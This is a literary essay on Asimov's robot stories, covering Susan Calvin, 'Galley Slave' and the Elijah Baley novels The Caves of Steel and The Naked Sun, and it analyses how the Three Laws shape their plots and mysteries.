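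### Calvin and the other women

Lenny can say more than Randow thought. At the end of the story it calls "Mommie, I want you", and Calvin hurries to "the only kind of baby she could ever have or love". This ending treats the story's best idea poorly, because Bogert has just dismissed her research programme as an excuse for keeping the robot, and the last line more or less supports his view.

Asimov repeatedly describes Calvin as cold. Shmoop's study guide *Susan Calvin* lists references in *I, Robot* to her cold eyes, face and way of speaking. In "Risk", a reporter describes her as having liquid helium in her eyes. The men who work with her disagree about what is wrong with her as a woman. In "Lenny", Lanning expects her to refuse to give way out of "feminine contrariness", and Bogert replies that he wouldn't call any part of her feminine.

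Readers have also complained that Asimov's other women are mostly wives who weep and keep house. Claire does both, and a makeover and an imaginary lover cure her low opinion of herself. In Asimov's defence, Larry's contempt for his wife is plainly part of what harms her, and Calvin tells him that Claire deserves his promotion more than he does. Calvin herself is usually the cleverest character present, and Lanning has lost count of the millions she has saved the company. Still, she seems to have had to give up everything else for her cleverness. She and Claire are the only women with much to do in these four stories, and neither is both competent and happy.

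### Professor Ninheimer's proofs

Asimov got the idea for "Galley Slave" from a telephone call. Horace Gold, the editor of *Galaxy*, wanted a story, but Asimov was busy reading the galley proofs of a biochemistry textbook. Galley proofs are long printed sheets on which an author makes corrections before the printer sets the pages. Gold suggested giving the job to someone else. Asimov replied that he couldn't trust anyone else with it, hung up, and had thought of the story before he got back to his attic. It became his favourite Calvin story, though he couldn't give a good reason.

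In 2033 Lanning persuades Northeastern University to lease the proofreading robot EZ-27, or Easy, for only a thousand dollars a year. The company hopes that if robots do well in universities, people will gradually accept them elsewhere on Earth. Easy can find every misprint in a book in the time it takes to turn the pages. A university committee votes thirteen to one to take it, with Simon Ninheimer, the head of sociology, voting against.

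Ninheimer later hands Easy the proofs of *Social Tensions Involved in Space-Flight and Their Resolution*, a book he has spent eight years on, and rebukes a young colleague for looking over the robot's work. The published book is full of grotesque distortions of other scholars' views. One scholar telephones in a fury to ask where he ever wrote that the police were the true criminals. Ninheimer sues U.S. Robots for $750,000.

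In court, Ninheimer testifies that Easy admitted changing the passages because the originals were unkind to certain groups of people, and the First Law prevented it from harming them. This sounds plausible to a judge who knows no robotics, and it is roughly how Tony would have reasoned. Calvin knows the testimony is perjury, because Easy can't follow advanced sociology well enough to tell whom it might hurt. She believes Ninheimer ordered Easy to make the changes and then to keep quiet about them. But robots can't legally testify, and everyone who could explain Easy's brain to the judge works for the defendant.

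### Why Easy kept quiet, and why it spoke

An order to keep quiet falls under the Second Law, and Calvin could have overcome it without much difficulty. Ninheimer, who had read one book on robotics, strengthened the order by telling Easy that he would lose his job if it told anyone what he had done. Talking would now harm a human being, so the First Law was holding Easy back. Calvin worked this out by asking questions that came gradually closer to the subject and measuring how Easy's hesitation increased.

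Calvin couldn't order Easy to talk, because a Second Law order gives way to the First Law. Telling it that its silence was hurting U.S. Robots wouldn't work either, since a corporation isn't a human being. Forcing it to talk would have damaged its brain. Ninheimer could release Easy most safely, by giving it a reason to speak that outweighed the risk to his job.

So the defence lawyer has Easy brought into court and calls Ninheimer as a defence witness. He politely asks whether a few bad passages can really be worth $750,000. Ninheimer replies passionately that his career is over and his life's purpose destroyed. He says sociologists will think him a fool or a maniac for generations, because some people will never believe that a robot made the changes.

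Before the speech, the only harm Easy knew of was that Ninheimer would lose his job if it talked. Now it hears that he stands to lose his reputation, his reason for living and his good name after death because people won't believe that a robot was responsible. The potential for speaking rises above the potential for silence, and Easy stands and says that it inserted the passages. Ninheimer jumps up and shouts at it for ignoring his instruction to keep its mouth shut. The judge asks what instruction he means, and he confesses.

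Calvin explains to Ninheimer afterwards that Easy was about to save him. What it had said so far was true, but it was going to take all the blame and deny that he was involved. The lie would have dealt with both harms, protecting his job and giving the doubters the robot's own word that it was to blame. It would probably have won him the case too, so the defence was taking a big risk. Calvin was counting on Ninheimer to assume that Easy would behave like a man and clear itself at his expense.

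People could steer Easy this way because it depended on them to tell it about harm. Easy didn't understand the book well enough to work out that falsifying it would ruin its author, so Ninheimer's ruin had little effect on it until he described it aloud. He had silenced Easy by describing one harm, then released it by describing a bigger one. A good liar could presumably do the same with invented harms.

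The other difficulty is that none of the Three Laws requires a robot to tell the truth. The First Law can even require it to lie, which is a problem in court, where the truth usually hurts somebody. The rule against robot witnesses seems unfair to the innocent side for most of the story, but it seems sound by the end.

### What orders to give the robot next

Calvin visits Ninheimer while he is packing and asks why he did it, since he would have ruined his reputation even if he had won. He says that machines have been replacing craftsmen for two hundred and fifty years. A potter's idea for a pot changes as he feels the clay and shapes it. Writing a book is the same, and correcting the proofs is part of it. Easy has taken over the proofs, and he expects later robots to write the text, search the sources and perhaps draw the conclusions. Scholars will be left with "the barren decisions concerning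 what orders to give the robot next". He wanted to save them from that by destroying U.S. Robots.

Calvin answers that typewriters and printing presses also come between an author and his work, and asks whether he wants to go back to illuminating manuscripts by hand. Ninheimer says those machines take away some of the work, but the robot would take all of it. She tells him he was bound to fail and leaves, feeling a little sorry for him despite trying not to.

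Ninheimer has the better argument here. A typewriter doesn't check sources or decide what follows from them, and Calvin never answers this point. Lanning made a stronger case earlier, when he asked why a professor capable of creative thought should spend two weeks looking for spelling mistakes that a robot can find in half an hour. But that only justifies handing over the dull parts, and Ninheimer doesn't find them dull. Asimov, who wouldn't let anyone else touch his proofs, must have had some sympathy with him. Blaha (2019), in *The Robot Stories by Isaac Asimov*, thinks the story is unique in Asimov's robot fiction for its ambivalence about whether robots will ultimately benefit people.

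In May 2023, Personal Anthology's *‘Galley Slave’ by Isaac Asimov* recommended the story for its "inevitable echo" of the argument over ChatGPT. The piece questions why Asimov could imagine a positronic brain in a man-sized robot but not in a handheld device. It also notes that Easy corrects and edits text rather than writing it from a prompt, but that Asimov got the worry right, because Ninheimer fears it will come to that.

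Scholars have since adopted AI tools much as Ninheimer's colleagues adopted Easy. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a survey in which 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools in 2025, up from 37% a year earlier, and blame some of the pressure to use them on a system that rewards speed and volume. But someone has to find out whether the tools' ideas are any good. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls this the biggest question the coming wave of AI-generated ideas raises for policymakers and science funders, and according to Stanford HAI, testing by experiment remains slow and expensive. Scientists therefore still have plenty to do besides giving orders, though much of it is testing and checking.

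The committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is closer to Ninheimer's view. It says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and for the 2027 conference it requires a video of an author explaining each paper. Authors may still use AI. The video can show whether they understand the result, but it won't restore the pleasure of working it out, which was Ninheimer's concern.

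## How can robots that obey the First Law be used in a murder?

Professor Ninheimer used a robot only to spoil a book, but murderers use robots built with the First Law in the two novels at the end of the hardback, *The Caves of Steel* (Asimov, 1953) and its sequel, *The Naked Sun*. In both detective stories, the detective has to work out what the robots did before he can explain the crime.

### Gold's idea and Campbell's objection

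Asimov Reviews points out that the hardback has introductions to the two novels, which the paperback lacks. In 1983 Asimov wrote a detailed history of both books to introduce a later edition of the first. On 19 April 1952, when he and Horace Gold were discussing a new serial for *Galaxy*, Gold suggested a robot novel. Asimov had used his robots only in short stories and wasn't sure they could fill a book. Gold proposed an overpopulated world in which robots were taking people's jobs. Asimov thought this too depressing, so Gold told him to add a murder and a detective with a robot partner. The robot would replace the detective if he failed to solve the murder.

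Milicia (2019), in *The Caves of Steel and The Naked Sun by Isaac Asimov*, likewise says that Gold persuaded Asimov to write the book. By Asimov's own account, Gold also supplied the setting, the partnership and the threat to the detective's job.

Campbell often said that a science-fiction mystery was a contradiction in terms. He thought an author could always cheat the reader by inventing some new technology to get the detective out of trouble. Asimov set out to prove him wrong. The Three Laws helped because the reader knows in advance what robots can't do, and the author has to stick to those limits.

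Asimov began the sequel, *The Naked Sun*, in October 1955. By then he was somewhat estranged from Campbell, who had taken up dianetics and flying saucers, but he felt guilty about giving Gold two serials in a row. He therefore offered the novel to Campbell, who accepted it at once and so published a science-fiction mystery himself.

### New York under a roof

*The Caves of Steel* takes place around the year 5000. Nearly all of Earth's eight billion people live in about eight hundred enclosed Cities, and hardly any of them can bear to be under the open sky. More than twenty million live in New York, where they eat in communal kitchens and wash in communal bathrooms. A person's job rating decides small privileges, such as a seat on the moving expressway during rush hour.

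The Spacers, whose ancestors left Earth, live in comfort on fifty thinly populated planets where robots do the work. They admit almost no immigrants. For twenty-five years they have had an outpost called Spacetown beside New York, and have urged Earth to bring robots into its Cities.

Robots are therefore taking jobs. At police headquarters, a grinning errand robot called R. Sammy (the R stands for "robot") has replaced a popular boy named Vince Barrett, who now works on the yeast farms. People who lose their ratings can end up in barracks, living on yeast mush. Elijah Baley, the detective, grew up in the barracks because his father lost his rating after an accident at a power plant.

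Losing jobs to robots is a better reason for disliking them than the Frankenstein complex. People at headquarters miss Vince Barrett and wonder who will lose their job next, but nobody thinks R. Sammy will turn on its maker. Asimov lets Baley sympathise with a woman who wants to smash robots because they take work from decent families. Smashing a robot won't get anyone's job back, but people want to do it because, as Baley reflects, they can't hit a government policy.

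### Baley and his partner

Someone has blown a hole in the chest of Roj Nemennuh Sarton, a Spacer expert on robots. The Commissioner of Police, Julius Enderby, gives Baley the case and a Spacer partner, R. Daneel Olivaw. Sarton had made Daneel in his own image, so that a robot could study Earth's people without their noticing. Baley has to work with Daneel but solve the case before he does, or the whole department may lose its jobs to robots.

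On Baley and Daneel's first evening together, a crowd gathers at a shoe shop to attack the robot clerks. Daneel climbs on a display case, draws a blaster and threatens to shoot the next person who moves. The crowd goes home. Baley is appalled, but Daneel tells him that he could never have fired, because he cannot hurt a human being.

The First Law evidently allows a robot to bluff. The bluff was risky, though, because people could have been crushed in a panic, and Baley thinks it worked by pure luck.

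Baley then makes two embarrassing mistakes about Daneel. He first announces in Spacetown that Daneel is Sarton in disguise, so there has been no murder. Daneel opens his arm and shows him the machinery. Baley next accuses Daneel of the murder, on the grounds that a robot without the First Law could have killed Sarton as easily as a man could.

Anthony Gerrigel, a roboticist from Washington, explains why nobody would have built a robot without the First Law. The mathematics of the positronic brain starts from the Three Laws, so engineers can't simply leave the First Law out. A brain without the Three Laws would need a new basic theory, which would take a large organisation many years to work out. Gerrigel also tests Daneel and finds that his First Law is in order.

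Gerrigel's explanation helps the mystery by ruling out every robot as the killer. It is a less satisfying answer to the worry about bad designers, because he shows that leaving out the First Law would be slow and expensive, but a government at war might pay for it. His explanation is also hard to reconcile with "Little Lost Robot", in which U.S. Robots had left out half of the First Law.

### How the blaster got to Spacetown

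The remaining problem is how anyone could have brought a weapon to Sarton. As Editor Eric explains, a killer from Earth had to come through an official entrance or cross the open country around Spacetown. The Spacers would find a blaster on anyone using the entrance, and no one from the Cities seems able to cross open country on foot. A robot could easily do so, but it couldn't shoot anyone.

Baley realises that the killer, Enderby, divided the job between himself and a robot. Enderby ordered R. Sammy to carry a blaster across the open country while he went in through the entrance unarmed. He took the blaster from the robot, fired it and handed it back. The Spacers couldn't find the weapon because R. Sammy had already carried it home. R. Sammy did nothing that the First Law forbids, because Enderby never told it what the blaster was for.

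Enderby hadn't planned to kill a human being either. He secretly belonged to the Medievalists, who hate robots and long for the days before the Cities, and he had come to destroy the robot Daneel. He nervously wiped his glasses and dropped them. Without them he couldn't tell Daneel from Sarton, who looked just like the robot, and he shot Sarton by mistake.

Later R. Sammy is destroyed too, and the evidence points to Baley. At 11 p.m. Baley tells Enderby that he knows who framed him and has one hour to catch the man. He finds the proof in a recording of the murder scene, which shows fragments of glass near the body.

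Asimov fairly gives the reader two clues in the first chapter, before revealing that anyone is dead. The first is that Enderby is wearing new glasses because he broke his old ones three days earlier, on the day of the murder. Baley even pictures him dropping them, but imagines that he did it when he heard about the murder. The second is that the robot R. Sammy does exactly what it is told and nothing else. After delivering a message, it stands in front of Baley until he tells it to go away, because Enderby forgot to order it back to work.

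P. Schuyler Miller, who reviewed the book for *Astounding* in 1954, called it "as honest a combination of science fiction and detection as we've seen". HiLobrow's *Golden Age Sci-Fi 75 (36)* praises the mystery and the world-building but criticizes long-winded exposition at the expense of action. The criticism is reasonable, because the action stops for several pages in the second chapter while Baley rides the expressway and thinks about the history of urban planning, although the plot needs his fear of the outdoors.

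### What Daneel learns about justice

The Spacers have given Daneel a special drive towards justice. Baley protests that justice is too abstract to build into a robot. Daneel has no trouble with it because he defines justice as "that which exists when all laws are enforced", as quoted in All The Tropes' *The Caves of Steel*. When Baley suggests that a law could be unjust, Daneel replies that this is impossible.

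Baley tries to explain what this leaves out by telling Daneel the Gospel story of the woman taken in adultery. The law says the crowd should stone her, but Jesus asks whoever is without sin to throw the first stone, and then lets her go. Daneel can follow the story, but his definition doesn't account for it.

By the end of the case, the Spacers no longer need Enderby prosecuted. They have decided that the Medievalists, who already dislike the Cities, are the people most likely to leave Earth and settle new planets. Enderby could help persuade them. Daneel now says that it is better to turn evil into good than to destroy it, and tells Enderby to "go, and sin no more", words that TV Tropes traces to Baley's story.

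Letting Enderby off is plainly unjust by Daneel's first definition, so Daneel has learned something. How much is less clear, because his makers want mercy at that moment, and the novel never shows whether he would have recommended it if they had wanted Enderby in prison.

### Solaria

In *The Naked Sun*, Earth's government sends Baley to Solaria, a Spacer planet with about ten thousand robots for each of its twenty thousand people. Solarians live alone or with a spouse on enormous estates. They talk constantly by three-dimensional image, which they call "viewing", and don't mind being naked while they do it. Most of them find meeting in person, which they call "seeing", disgusting. They have children only to replace the dead, and robots do much of the child-rearing on a baby farm.

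Someone has clubbed to death Rikaine Delmarre, the scientist in charge of the baby farm. Solarians suspect his wife, Gladia, since hardly anyone else could have borne to be in the room with him. She was found unconscious near the body and remembers nothing. There is no weapon at the scene. A robot saw the attack, but seeing Delmarre harmed has ruined its brain, and the other robots have cleaned the room.

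Daneel is there too, passing as a human Spacer. He won't let Baley travel outdoors, because Baley is terrified of open spaces and the First Law requires Daneel to keep him from harm. The house robots treat Daneel as a master because he looks like one, so Baley gets away by showing them that Daneel is a robot and ordering them to hold him.

*The Caves of Steel* established that a robot can't knowingly kill. In *The Naked Sun*, Baley takes this for granted and asks what a person can hide from a robot.

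### Poison in two steps

Hannis Gruer, Solaria's head of security, collapses from poison while Baley is viewing him at dinner. Baley is far away and can only shout for Gruer's robots, which save his life. Robots had also prepared and served the dinner, and any robot that knew of the poison would have refused to serve it. Baley explains to Jothan Leebig, the planet's leading roboticist, how someone could have poisoned Gruer anyway.

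First, the poisoner tells one robot to add a liquid to a glass of milk. He says the liquid is harmless, he only wants to see its effect on milk, and he will throw the mixture away. The robot has no reason to object, because it doesn't expect anyone to drink the milk. He then orders it to forget what it has done, as Payne ordered AL-76 to do.

A second robot, which knows nothing about the liquid, then receives an order to serve the milk, and obeys because this is an ordinary household job. A single robot told to do both things would have asked what the liquid was, and might have hesitated even after being assured that it was safe. Together the two robots poison someone, but neither knows enough for the First Law to stop them.

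Baley concludes that people have been quoting the First Law wrongly. He says a robot must do nothing that, *to its knowledge*, will harm a human being, and must not knowingly let one come to harm. This also explains how Lenny, a robot that didn't know its own strength, could break a man's arm. Nobody had deceived Lenny, but a poisoner who understands robots can decide in advance what each one will know. Solaria is ideal for this because its people leave almost everything to robots and rarely watch them work.

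### The arm

The poisoner is Leebig himself. Delmarre had opposed his work, and Gruer was investigating a plot that Delmarre had uncovered. Leebig knew that the Delmarres quarrelled bitterly and that one of their robots had detachable arms. He instructed it to detach an arm and give it to Gladia during a quarrel. She hit her husband with it and then blacked out. Nobody found the weapon because the arm was back on the robot.

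Handing over an arm, like carrying a blaster, is harmless in itself. The First Law was still working, but the robot learned what the order was for only when Delmarre was dying. By then it was too late to help him, and the knowledge destroyed the robot's brain.

This is less convincing than the milk. R. Sammy wasn't told of any danger, but the Delmarres' robot was standing next to a furious woman with a club in her hand. The First Law required it to intervene, and Asimov's robots are usually very quick. Tony, for example, caught Claire Belmont as she fell off a ladder. The solution works only if Gladia struck before the robot understood what she was about to do.

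Gladia's part in the crime is a little like the robots', because Leebig put a weapon in her hand without telling her why. But she knew what a blow would do and had no First Law to stop her, so Baley's decision to keep her role secret is generous. She moves to Aurora, another Spacer planet, where she can have human company.

### Ships with no one aboard

Leebig had a much larger plan, which was to build warships with positronic brains and no crew. Such a ship would assume that other ships had no crew either and would attack them without hesitation. Its makers could also block messages from the enemy, which might reveal that there were people on board.

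The ships would have the complete First Law, so Gerrigel's assurance that no one could practically build a brain without it would be no protection. Leebig needed only to give the ships a false belief about other ships and prevent them from correcting it. Poisoning Gruer required a careful lie to particular robots on one occasion, but a single false belief could make a whole fleet dangerous for years.

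When Daneel comes to arrest him, Leebig kills himself because he can't bear the thought of being near another person. He doesn't know that Daneel is a robot. Daneel causes the death by walking towards him, even though Daneel's First Law has passed an expert's test.

Floyd C. Gale, reviewing *The Naked Sun* in *Galaxy*, called it "an interesting exercise in scientific detection" and thought that Asimov was laying the groundwork for a new kind of science-fiction detective story. Asimov privately thought *The Naked Sun* was better than the first book. Its crimes make fuller use of the Laws. R. Sammy's task with the blaster in the first book didn't require a robot, but the poisoning in *The Naked Sun* depends entirely on how a robot decides whether to obey.

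### Too few robots and too many

Asimov described the two settings as opposites, one with many people and few robots, the other with few people and many robots. Their inhabitants also have opposite fears, since Baley can hardly bear to be under the open sky and Solarians can hardly bear to be in a room together. Neither society seems able to change, because Earth's people are afraid to leave their Cities and the Spacers are too comfortable to want anything new.

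Asimov was harder on Solaria than on Earth's City. He liked enclosed spaces and, as All The Tropes notes, didn't necessarily mean the City to be dystopian. Its people are crowded and short of meat, but they marry for love, gossip in the bathrooms and form mobs. When Baley gets home, he reports that the things Earth envies about Solaria are weaknesses. With so many robots, so few people and such long lives, Solarians have little reason to cooperate or take risks. Baley also thinks that Earth has shut itself in and must learn to go outside.

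The Spacers in *The Caves of Steel* use the name C/Fe, from the chemical symbols for carbon and iron, for a better arrangement in which humans and robots share a culture on equal terms. Asimov planned to show this balance in a third novel, set on Aurora, which he started in July 1958. He gave up after four chapters because he felt he could handle neither the romance nor an equal mixture of humans and robots. The third Baley novel, *The Robots of Dawn*, did not appear until 1983 and used nothing from the abandoned one.
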